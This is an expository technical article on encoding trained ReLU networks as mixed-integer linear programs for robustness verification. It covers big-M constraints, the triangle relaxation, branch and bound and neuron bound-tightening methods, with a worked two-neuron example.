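# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of ReLU networks

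## Neural network verification as an integer program

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply ReLU(s) = max(0, s), the "rectified linear unit", to a weighted sum s of their inputs. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) encoding describes a trained ReLU network exactly, using linear constraints and yes-or-no variables that each record whether one neuron's sum is positive. A general-purpose optimisation solver can then search over all allowed inputs at once and either prove a statement about the network or find an input that makes it false. The same encoding can also be used inside larger optimisation models, where a network stands in for a process that is hard to write down. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys both uses.

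Researchers seek proofs of robustness because testing can miss failures. Classifiers that do well on ordinary test images often fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they still look much like the originals. A classifier that resists one attack may still fail against another. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new attacks defeated several published defences.

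### Networks, input sums and properties

A feedforward network consists of layers. The neurons of the first layer read the input vector x, and those of each later layer read the outputs of the layer before. A neuron has a weight vector w and a number b, its bias, which training has already fixed. From the vector h of values that it reads, it computes the input sum

s = w·h + b

and passes on y = max(0, s). The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out, so the outputs of the whole network are plain weighted sums. Where s is positive, the neuron is active and y = s. Where s is zero or negative, it is inactive and y = 0. Nothing else in the network is nonlinear, so on any set of inputs over which no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network reduces to a single linear function plus a constant.

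A verification question asks whether a given property of the network's output holds for every input in a given set. MILP suits the question when the set is a polyhedron (a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities) and the property is a linear inequality on the output. Tjeng and colleagues also allow unions of polyhedra and properties that combine linear inequalities with "and" or "or".

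The standard case is an image classifier, which computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image of class i, each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε and must stay between 0 and 1. These linear constraints define a box around the image. As Huchette and colleagues explain, a solver tests the classifier against another class k by maximising score k minus score i over this box. If the maximum is positive, the solver has found an altered image on which class k scores higher than class i. If it is negative, the box contains no such image. Many classifiers also convert the scores to probabilities with a nonlinear function called softmax, but the encoding can omit this step because it preserves the order of the scores.

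Some questions cover much larger regions than the neighbourhood of one image. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and gives advice such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

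All these questions reduce to finding a global optimum. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) check a property c·o ≥ b of an output vector o by adding a final layer that computes c·o − b and minimizing its output. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample; otherwise the property holds, and the minimum is the margin.

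### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to solve by hand, and it serves as the example from here on. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

o = y1 + y2 − x1

The term −x1 is a direct connection from input to output. It is linear, so it causes no difficulty. We want to check whether o is always at most 1.5.

Each of the two input sums can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

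| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Where this happens | y1 | y2 | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 | 0 | x2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x2 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | x1 − x2 | −x2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 0 | −x1 |

In the top row, x1 is at least as large as |x2|, so the output x1 is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The other rows work the same way, so o = max(|x1|, |x2|) everywhere. On the square of allowed inputs, the exact range of o is [0, 1], with 0 at the centre and 1 on the edges, so the answer is yes, with a margin of 0.5. A solver has to reach this answer without the formula, using only the three equations and the limits on x1 and x2.

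### Relaxation and branch and bound

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve every LP in polynomial time. A MILP also requires some of the variables to be integers, and a binary variable can only be 0 or 1. In the encoding of a network, a binary variable for a neuron is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and big-M constraints link this variable to the neuron's input sum and output.

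The whole-number requirement makes the problem hard, and solvers begin by dropping it, which leaves an LP called the LP relaxation. Every feasible solution of the MILP is also feasible for the relaxation, so in a maximisation the relaxation's optimum is at least as high as the MILP's. *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer by the commercial solver maker Gurobi, describes the next steps. If the relaxed solution satisfies the whole-number requirement, it also solves the MILP. Usually, though, some binary variable has a fractional value, such as 0.7. The solver then branches by creating two subproblems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and solves the LP relaxation of each in turn.

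The best true solution found so far is called the incumbent. The solver can discard, or prune, a subproblem if its relaxation has no solution or if the relaxation's optimum is no better than the incumbent's value, because the subproblem then cannot contain a better solution. The larger of the incumbent's value and the highest relaxation optimum among the remaining subproblems is an upper bound on the answer, and the search ends when this bound equals the incumbent's value. In a minimisation, all the directions reverse. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced this method, called branch and bound, in 1960.

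In verification, finding candidates for the incumbent takes almost no computation, because running any allowed input through the network gives a true value of the output. Computing good bounds takes much more. The search can stop early because only the comparison with a threshold matters. Bunel and colleagues note that a solver may halt as soon as it finds one violating input, and may prune any subproblem whose bound already rules out a violation.

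With a crude relaxation, the example network shows the whole process. On the square, neither input sum exceeds 2. The relaxation replaces the equation y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) with three inequalities, y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2 and y1 ≤ 2, and treats y2 the same way. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, uses this relaxation. The largest o is now 5, at x1 = −1 and y1 = y2 = 2, where the real network gives 1. Since 5 exceeds 1.5, the relaxation does not yet settle the verification question.

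We next branch on the sign of x1 + x2. If it is at least zero, then y1 = x1 + x2 and o = x2 + y2. If it is at most zero, then y1 = 0 and o = y2 − x1. The LP bound on o is 3 in both cases, which is not good enough, so we branch on the sign of x1 − x2 in both subproblems. This gives the four rows of the table, each an ordinary LP with maximum 1, and completes the proof after seven LPs. Proving only that o is at most 4 would have taken three LPs, because the two bounds of 3 would have been enough. A tighter relaxation can save work in the same way, and the big-M encoding has a tighter one than the crude inequalities used here.

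Commercial solvers add presolve, heuristics, and cuts to this basic scheme. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search, and heuristics look for better incumbents during it. Cuts are linear inequalities that remove fractional points but no true solution. For example, suppose three binary variables satisfy 7a + 4b + 5c ≤ 15. They cannot all equal 1, because 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, so a + b + c ≤ 2 is a valid cut. It excludes the point a = b = c = 3/4, which the relaxation would otherwise allow. According to Gurobi, practitioners generally regard cuts as the largest single source of recent progress in integer programming.

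### Stable neurons and the number of cases

Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's input sum s lies between l and u for every allowed input. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, and methods for finding them range from simple interval arithmetic to solving an LP for each bound. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs s. In both cases the neuron is called stable. A linear equation describes it completely, so it needs no binary variable, and a modeller can delete it or absorb it into the weights of the next layer. If l < 0 < u, the bounds don't determine the sign of s, and the neuron is called unstable. Definitions differ slightly at the boundary. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) counts a neuron as active only if l > 0, which can cause an unnecessary case split but never a wrong answer.

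Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region as well as the weights. On the full square, both sums in the example range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. With x1 and x2 limited to [0, 1], the sum x1 + x2 is never negative, and only the other neuron needs a binary variable. With x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both sums stay between 0.25 and 1.25, so the network computes o = x1 and the encoding needs no binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier could handle large networks partly because a large share of neurons are stable in small boxes around images.

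If k neurons are unstable, there are 2^k ways to set them active or inactive, and each choice leaves an LP. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so if none were stable, there would be more than 10^90 LPs. Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth occurs in practice when a solver simply splits on each ReLU, and that the approach works only for very small networks.

Many of the 2^k combinations may not occur for any input. Three neurons over the same two inputs define three lines in a plane, which divide it into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight combinations never occurs. A single layer of n neurons over d inputs has at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) combinations when d ≤ n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For 50 neurons and five inputs, this bound is about 2.4 million, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15. Depth can increase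 the number of combinations that occur. Huchette and colleagues construct a network with one input and L layers of four neurons whose output has 4^L linear pieces.

Almost certainly, no method can avoid the enumeration on every instance. Katz and colleagues claimed that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases. Their proof had gaps. To show that the problem is in NP, they proposed guessing a violating input and checking it, but they did not show that some violating input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this by guessing which neurons are active and solving the LP that remains. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete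 Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies that number as the parameter that makes the problem hard. Restricting the architecture helps very little, since the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Verification can remain hard even when a network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. Enumerating them takes time polynomial in n for fixed d and ℓ, but quickly becomes impractical as d or ℓ grows. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. These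 worst-case results don't determine how hard it is to verify a particular trained network on a small box, where most neurons may be stable and good bounds may prune most of the rest.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to decide whether a property holds. It solves a relaxation once and proves the property if the resulting bound clears the threshold. Otherwise, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "unknown" until someone refines the bound or finds a counterexample. In the example network, the property is true, but the crude relaxation alone cannot prove it because its bound of 5 does not clear the threshold of 1.5.

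A complete verifier, given enough time and exact arithmetic, always ends with a proof or a violating input. A MILP solver applied to an exact encoding is complete, apart from rounding errors, but completeness does not require MILP. Zhou and colleagues say that leading verifiers now combine branch and bound with bound propagation, which passes bounds through the layers without an LP solver and runs well on graphics processors. In practice users set a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier then leaves some questions open, just as an incomplete one does. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can answer more of them if given more time.

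There are several kinds of evidence about how well the encodings work. A proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but it seldom predicts running time. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one ingredient, such as the neuron bounds, and keep the rest fixed, so they can attribute a difference in speed to that change, at least on the networks they tried. Trials on whole networks show how large a problem a complete tool can handle with all its ingredients combined. Competitions rank many tools on the same problems under the same rules, but explain less about why some tools do better. Applications show whether the answers arrive in time to be useful.

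## What is proved about the big-M encoding of one ReLU

Take one unstable neuron with input sum s, output y = max(0, s) and pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable z and replaces the equation for y with four linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ s

y ≤ u·z

y ≤ s − l·(1 − z)

The first two inequalities hold for every ReLU. The other two depend on z. When z = 0, the third requires y ≤ 0, while the fourth becomes y ≤ s − l and has no effect. When z = 1, the fourth requires y ≤ s, while the third becomes y ≤ u and has no effect. In integer programming, a "big-M" constraint is one that a binary variable can switch off using a large enough constant, traditionally written M. Here the constants are u and −l. If s reaches both bounds, neither constant can be smaller. For example, with a coefficient below u, the third inequality would exclude the inputs at which s = u.

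*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes big-M as the most widely used formulation for ReLUs and the choice of its coefficients as crucial in practice. Short proofs establish both the exactness of the encoding and the effect of the coefficients.

### Exactness

For every s between l and u, the encoding has to allow the true output and no other. Tjeng and colleagues argue by cases on z, and Gokavarapu (2025) writes out both directions of the proof in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*.

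If z = 0, the first and third inequalities give 0 ≤ y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then gives s ≤ 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth give s ≤ y ≤ s, so y = s, and the first then gives s ≥ 0. In both cases y = max(0, s), so the encoding allows no incorrect output.

For the other direction, take any s between l and u. If s ≤ 0, set z = 0 and y = 0. The four inequalities become 0 ≥ 0, 0 ≥ s, 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ s − l, which are all true. If s ≥ 0, set z = 1 and y = s. The inequalities become s ≥ 0, s ≥ s, s ≤ u and s ≤ s, which are also all true. The encoding therefore allows the true ReLU output for every s between l and u.

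When s = 0, z can be either 0 or 1, and y = 0 in both cases. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, call the value of z "immaterial" here. The choice of z can't change the answer to a verification question because it doesn't change the network's output.

To encode a whole network, a modeller writes the four inequalities for each unstable neuron, and linear equations for the stable neurons and all the input sums. Once the network's input is fixed, these constraints determine every s and y, layer by layer, and every z except where s = 0. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, state the result as a theorem about polyhedra: some input in a set I produces an output in a set O if and only if the combined constraints have a solution. Gokavarapu also proves that the MILP has a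 solution exactly when there is a solution to the corresponding logical formula, in which each neuron satisfies either "s ≤ 0 and y = 0" or "s ≥ 0 and y = s".

If there is no further condition on the output, running any allowed input through the network gives a solution of these constraints. Fischetti and Jo point out that in many other big-M models, finding any solution is hard.

These results assume valid bounds. In the example network of the previous section, both input sums range from −2 to 2. If a modeller entered −0.5 and 0.5 by mistake, the inequalities would exclude every input with |x1| + |x2| > 0.5. The solver would then report 0.5 as the largest value of o and certify the false claim that o ≤ 0.9. Bounds that are too wide leave the encoding exact but weaken its relaxation.

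### From the relaxation to the triangle

The LP relaxation lets z take any value from 0 to 1. For a given s, the third inequality then allows a larger y as z grows, and the fourth allows a smaller one, because l is negative. The largest possible y therefore occurs where the two limits meet:

u·z = s − l·(1 − z), so z = (s − l)/(u − l)

This z is the fraction of the way from l to u at which s lies. Substituting it into y ≤ u·z gives

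y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) prove the result this way in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. Gokavarapu instead eliminates z by algebra. The third inequality gives z ≥ y/u. Since l is negative, the fourth then gives y ≤ s − l + l·y/u, which rearranges to the same formula.

In the (s, y) plane, the boundary of the new inequality is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, the inequality encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU between l and u forms the two lower sides. Any convex set that contains this graph also contains the three corners, and therefore the whole triangle. So the triangle is the convex hull of the graph, and no convex relaxation of s and y that uses only l and u can be tighter.

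Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, formulated the triangle without a binary variable. His verifier uses a SAT solver, a program for logical formulas, to choose which neurons are active. Before each new choice, an LP solver checks whether the choices made so far are still possible. Ehlers wrote the triangle's three inequalities directly into that LP. Tjeng and colleagues noted that relaxing z in their encoding gives Ehlers' formulation, and Liao and colleagues call the equivalence folklore. A verifier that needs only the relaxation can therefore drop z, use three inequalities per neuron, and get the same bound, as long as z appears nowhere else in the model.

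### How the bounds set the size of the triangle

The triangle has a base of length −l along the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. For a given s, y can exceed the ReLU's value in the relaxation by at most the vertical distance between the upper edge and the ReLU. This gap is u(s − l)/(u − l) to the left of zero, where it grows with s. It is −l(u − s)/(u − l) to the right, where it shrinks as s grows. The gap is therefore largest at s = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l).

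| l | u | Area | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| −1 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| −9 | 9 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.099 |

Doubling both bounds doubles the largest gap and quadruples the area. Widening either bound always enlarges the triangle, because the graph over the narrower interval is part of the graph over the wider one. The largest gap is smaller than both −l and u, so it is small whenever one bound is close to zero, even if the other is far away, as in the last row. If one bound reaches zero, the triangle becomes a line segment and the neuron is stable.

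The crude relaxation from the previous section replaces the triangle's slanted upper edge with the horizontal line y = u. For bounds of −2 and 2 on s, it covers an area of 6 instead of 2, and at s = −2 it allows y = 2, where the triangle allows only 0.

If neither bound is finite, the encoding can't be written. If a modeller uses enormous constants instead, the relaxation barely limits how large y can be. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) warned in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* that large constants weaken the LP relaxation. They computed smaller ones with interval arithmetic, starting from limits on the network's inputs.

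### Versions from 2017 and 2018

Several groups published versions of the encoding at about the same time, and they differed mainly in their constants. Lomuscio and Maganti used one "sufficiently large" M for all neurons, with a binary variable that equals 1 when the neuron is inactive. With z as defined here, their upper limits are

y ≤ M·z and y ≤ s + M·(1 − z)

Cheng and colleagues give each neuron its own M, large enough that −M ≤ s and y ≤ M. They list six inequalities, but two follow from the other four. For example, s ≤ M·z follows from s ≤ y and y ≤ M·z.

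Fischetti and Jo, whose journal version appeared in 2018, began by splitting the input sum into a positive part y and a negative part t, so that s = y − t with both parts at least zero. This split is not unique, because adding the same amount to y and t leaves s unchanged. Minimising y + t would remove the surplus, but it would also interfere with the real objective and tend to push the input sums towards zero. Requiring y·t ≤ 0 would work too, but that condition is not linear. They chose a binary variable that forces one of the parts to be zero, and passed this rule to the solver as a logical implication. Solvers can convert such implications into linear inequalities, with one constant for each part:

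y ≤ u·z and t ≤ −l·(1 − z)

Substituting t = y − s turns the second of these into y ≤ s − l·(1 − z) and turns t ≥ 0 into y ≥ s, so the model is the same as the one at the start of this section. Fischetti and Jo did not claim to have invented it. They had learned of a similar model that other researchers developed independently to count a network's linear regions.

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the four inequalities in the form used here. According to their comparison of earlier MILP verifiers, only Fischetti and Jo had used separate bounds.

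Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, gives a triangle of area M²/2 with a largest gap of M/2. This changes nothing if the bounds are symmetric. For a neuron with bounds −1 and 9, however, M is 9, and the largest gap rises from 0.9 to 4.5 (see the table). Adding the constraint l ≤ s ≤ u cuts off the left end of the larger triangle but leaves the gap at s = 0 unchanged.

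A single constant for the whole network can be much worse, because it has to cover the neuron with the widest range. If one input sum reaches 1,000, a neuron whose sum stays between −1 and 1 gets a largest gap of 500 instead of 0.5. All these versions are exact and give the same final answer, but their solve times can differ greatly. When Tjeng and colleagues switched their verifier to symmetric constants, it became more than a thousand times slower on one classifier.

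### Seven nodes for the example network

For the example network, the question is whether o = y1 + y2 − x1 is at most 1.5. Its input sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, both have bounds −2 and 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is y ≤ 1 + s/2:

y1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2

y2 ≤ 1 + (x1 − x2)/2

Adding these gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1, and so o ≤ 2. The relaxation can reach 2 at every input in the square. At the centre, for instance, it allows y1 = y2 = 1 with both binary variables at 1/2, although the real network outputs 0 there. This bound is much tighter than the crude relaxation's 5, but it doesn't prove the property, so the solver has to branch.

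Let z1 and z2 be the binary variables of the two neurons, and suppose the solver branches on z1. If z1 = 1, then y1 = x1 + x2, and the output is

o = x2 + y2 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2

The right-hand side is 2 at the input (1, 1), so the bound has not improved. If z1 = 0, then y1 = 0, and the output is

o = y2 − x1 ≤ 1 − (x1 + x2)/2

This is 2 at (−1, −1). Branching on z2 first gives the same bound of 2, reached at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Recomputing the neuron bounds after the first branching doesn't help either, because both halves of the square contain the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the other sum, x1 − x2, still takes its extreme values of 2 and −2.

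The bound falls to 1, the maximum in each of the four cases worked out earlier, only when both binary variables are integers.

| Binary variables with a fixed value | Number of LPs | Bound, crude relaxation | Bound, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| One | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Basic branch and bound therefore visits 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes to prove that o ≤ 1.5. The crude relaxation also needed seven, so the triangle relaxation doesn't reduce the count. For the weaker claim o ≤ 2.5, the triangle relaxation needs one LP, while the crude relaxation still needs seven.

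Looser bounds on the same network can require solving more LPs. If the modeller replaces −2 and 2 with −M and M for some M larger than 2, the first relaxation gives o ≤ M, and fixing one binary variable gives o ≤ 1 + M/2. Proving o ≤ 2.5 takes one LP with M = 2, three with M = 3, and seven with M = 4. With M = 100, the first relaxation gives o ≤ 100, but the four cases with both binary variables fixed still give o ≤ 1.

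The bounds −2 and 2 are symmetric, so separate constants make no difference on the full square. If x1 lies in [0, 1] instead, both sums range from −1 to 2. With separate constants, the upper edge of each triangle is then y ≤ 2(s + 1)/3, which gives o ≤ (x1 + 4)/3 and so a bound of 5/3. With M = 2 the bound is still 2, while the true maximum is 1.

### Ideal for one variable

Integer programmers measure the strength of an encoding by comparing its relaxation with the convex hull of the set it describes. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard terms "sharp" and "ideal". An encoding is sharp if its relaxation becomes the convex hull once the auxiliary variables, here z, are eliminated. It is ideal if every corner of the relaxation has whole-number values for the integer variables. Every ideal encoding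 is sharp, but some sharp encodings are not ideal.

The derivation of the triangle shows that the big-M encoding is sharp when s is a single variable with bounds l and u. Gokavarapu calls this result "ideality", but his proof shows only that eliminating z gives the convex hull, which Anderson and colleagues call sharpness. They state the stronger result that the encoding is ideal, and say it follows from inspection.

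The inspection goes as follows. In the three-dimensional space of s, y and z, the relaxation is a tetrahedron with corners

(l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1)

Each of the four big-M inequalities holds with equality at exactly three of the tetrahedron's four corners, so each one defines a face. For example, y = u·z holds at every corner except (0, 0, 1). The encoding is ideal because z is 0 or 1 at every corner. Projecting the tetrahedron along the z-axis gives Ehlers' triangle, because (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) project to the same point.

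An LP over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner, and every corner here satisfies the whole-number requirement. A solver can therefore maximise any linear function of s, y and z for one such neuron without branching.

Anderson and colleagues caution that combining ideal encodings of several neurons may not give an ideal encoding. For example, a network with one input x in [−1, 1] can have two neurons y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = ReLU(−x), so that y1 − y2 = x for every input. Because each triangle constrains only its own neuron, the two together allow y1 = 1/2 and y2 = 0 at x = 0, which makes the difference 1/2 instead of 0.

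Anderson and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the guarantee can also fail for a single neuron when s is a weighted sum of several inputs. This happens because the big-M inequalities depend only on the value of the sum, not on the individual inputs that produced it.

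## Procedures for bounding the input of each neuron

The big-M constraints of a neuron require a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input sum s. The tightest bounds are the minimum and maximum of s over all allowed inputs. Finding them can be as hard as the verification problem itself, so most procedures use a relaxation, which is a larger set that contains everything the network can produce. The resulting bounds are valid but may be loose.

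In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) describe two ways to enlarge the feasible set when bounding a neuron's input. A modeller can replace earlier layers with the ranges of their outputs, or let binary variables take fractional values. Interval arithmetic does both, and the procedures that require the most computation do neither.

### Interval arithmetic

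Suppose a neuron computes s = w1·h1 + … + wn·hn + b, and each value hj lies between aj and cj. To get the largest possible sum, interval arithmetic takes the upper end of each range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative:

u = b + (sum of wj·cj over positive weights) + (sum of wj·aj over negative weights)

Exchanging aj and cj gives l. The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and this range becomes an input range for the next layer. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, write the calculation with midpoints and radii. The midpoint of s is the weighted sum of the input midpoints plus b, and its radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by its |wj|. Both methods take about twice as much arithmetic as evaluating the neuron.

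These bounds are exact in the first layer when the input region is a box. No input can give a sum above u, because each term wj·xj is at most its value in the formula. The corner where xj = cj for positive weights and xj = aj for the others reaches u, and it lies in the box because each coordinate can vary independently. The opposite corner gives l. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only intervals for the first layer. If the input region is a polyhedron with slanted sides, it may not contain these corners, and each exact first-layer bound then requires solving an LP.

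This guarantee does not hold for later layers, because their inputs depend on one another. In the example network, interval arithmetic gives the correct bounds of −2 and 2 for both input sums, so y1 and y2 each lie in [0, 2]. For o = y1 + y2 − x1, it then gives [−1, 5], although the exact range is [0, 1]. An output of 5 would need y1 = 2, y2 = 2 and x1 = −1 at the same input, but y1 is 2 only at (1, 1) and y2 is 2 only at (1, −1), and x1 is 1 at both.

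The error of interval arithmetic can grow exponentially with depth. Let p and q lie in [−1, 1], and let two neurons compute p + q + 10 and p − q + 10. Both outputs range from 8 to 12, and interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly. A neuron in the next layer that adds them computes 2p + 20, which ranges from 18 to 22, but interval arithmetic gives 16 to 24. A neuron that subtracts them computes 2q, and its interval is also twice as wide as the true range. If large enough biases keep every neuron active, each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true ranges. Sosnin and Tsay report exponential weakening as a general problem, citing Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*.

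### Substituting linear bounds backwards

In the network just described, substituting one layer's formula into the next would have given exact bounds, because p and q would have cancelled correctly. CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related bound-propagation methods, extend this idea to unstable neurons by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. The upper line is the slanted edge of the triangle and gives y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). The lower line gives y ≥ αs for some slope α between 0 and 1, which is valid because αs never exceeds max(0, s).

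To bound a neuron from above, the method writes the neuron's input sum as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output with a positive weight by its upper line and each output with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's input sums, which the method rewrites in terms of the outputs one layer further back. It repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain, then uses the interval formula to find the maximum over the box. For a lower bound, it swaps the upper and lower lines. Each ReLU gets only one lower line because, as Huchette and colleagues explain, keeping both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s would make the number of inequalities grow exponentially as the method moved back through the layers.

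For the example network, substituting the upper lines into o gives the triangle bound from the previous section, o ≤ 2. With slopes α1 and α2, the lower lines give

o ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

CROWN and DeepPoly give each neuron's lower line a slope of 0 if −l is larger than u and 1 if u is larger, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. In this example the two areas are equal, and every combination of zeros and ones gives a lower bound of −1. Setting both slopes to 1/2 makes the right-hand side 0 at every input, which gives the exact bound of 0. Some earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin, always make the lower line parallel to the upper one, which happens to give slopes of 1/2 here. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

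In a network with n neurons per layer, bounding one neuron's input takes roughly n² multiplications for each earlier layer, compared with about n in total for interval arithmetic. The bounds are looser than they could be because a relaxation with a single lower line covers a larger region than the triangle relaxation, and even the triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately.

### Two linear programs per neuron

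Optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT) uses a solver to compute each neuron's bounds. In its LP version, the solver maximises and then minimises the neuron's input sum over the LP relaxation of all earlier layers. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it needs up to 600 LPs for each input region.

The LP gives the tightest bound that the triangles of the earlier neurons allow. Backward substitution can't do better with the same triangles, because it only adds up inequalities that the LP contains or implies. For example, the line y ≥ αs is a weighted average of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s. With the best slopes, backward substitution does equally well, and Sosnin and Tsay note that a fully converged α-CROWN gives the same bounds as LP-based OBBT. In practice, the search may stop before it finds those slopes. On a control network with six layers of ten neurons, 20 iterations of α-CROWN gave a wider average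 output range than the LPs (36.5 against 33.4) and took longer to run.

For the example network, the two LPs give [0, 2]. The upper end is again the triangle bound. For the lower end, the triangles imply that y1 + y2 is at least 0 and at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, so o ≥ |x1| ≥ 0. The bounds on both input sums were already exact, so the triangles cause all of the remaining error.

Each neuron requires two LPs, and the LPs are larger in deeper layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that the computation scales poorly to deep and large networks. It can still be worthwhile. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* tested 1,080 trained networks and found that LP-based bounds reduced solution times to 0.57 of their previous values, in geometric mean over the problems solved both with and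 without them.

If each neuron's relaxation depends only on its input sum, a procedure must explicitly account for the binary variables to improve on these LPs. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that this is true of any procedure. However, Sosnin and Tsay started from a stronger formulation of each neuron and reduced the average output range of the control network from 33.4 to 26.5 with LPs alone.

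### Keeping the binary variables

If the solver keeps every binary variable in the earlier layers, each bound is the optimum of a MILP and is exact. For the example network, this gives o the range [0, 1]. Tjeng and colleagues call this procedure "full" and point out that, in the worst case, solve time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. For neurons near the output, each MILP is almost as large as the original verification problem, and each neuron requires two, one for the lower bound and one for the upper.

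A modeller can reduce the computation by relaxing only some of the binary variables. The bounds remain valid and are never looser than the LP's, but they may be no tighter. In the example network, the upper bound on o stays at 2 unless both binary variables are required to be integers, as the earlier branching showed.

The solver can also stop early. Tjeng and colleagues observe, contrary to a claim by Cheng and colleagues, that the solver's upper bound on s is a valid u at any point during the maximisation. The incumbent's value may be below the true maximum, so it is not a safe choice for u.

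The table compares the procedures on the example network and in two sets of experiments. Sosnin and Tsay averaged the width of the output range over 100 versions of their six-layer control network. Zhao and colleagues averaged the width of the bounds on ReLU inputs over 85 verification problems for handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Procedure | Range of o in the example | Output width, control networks | Bound width, digit classifiers |
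|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 5] | 130.3 | 2,028 |
| CROWN | [−1, 2] | 51.6 | 96.2 |
| α-CROWN | [0, 2] | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| OBBT with LPs | [0, 2] | 33.4 | not tested |
| OBBT with MILPs | [0, 1] | 22.8 | 12.9 |

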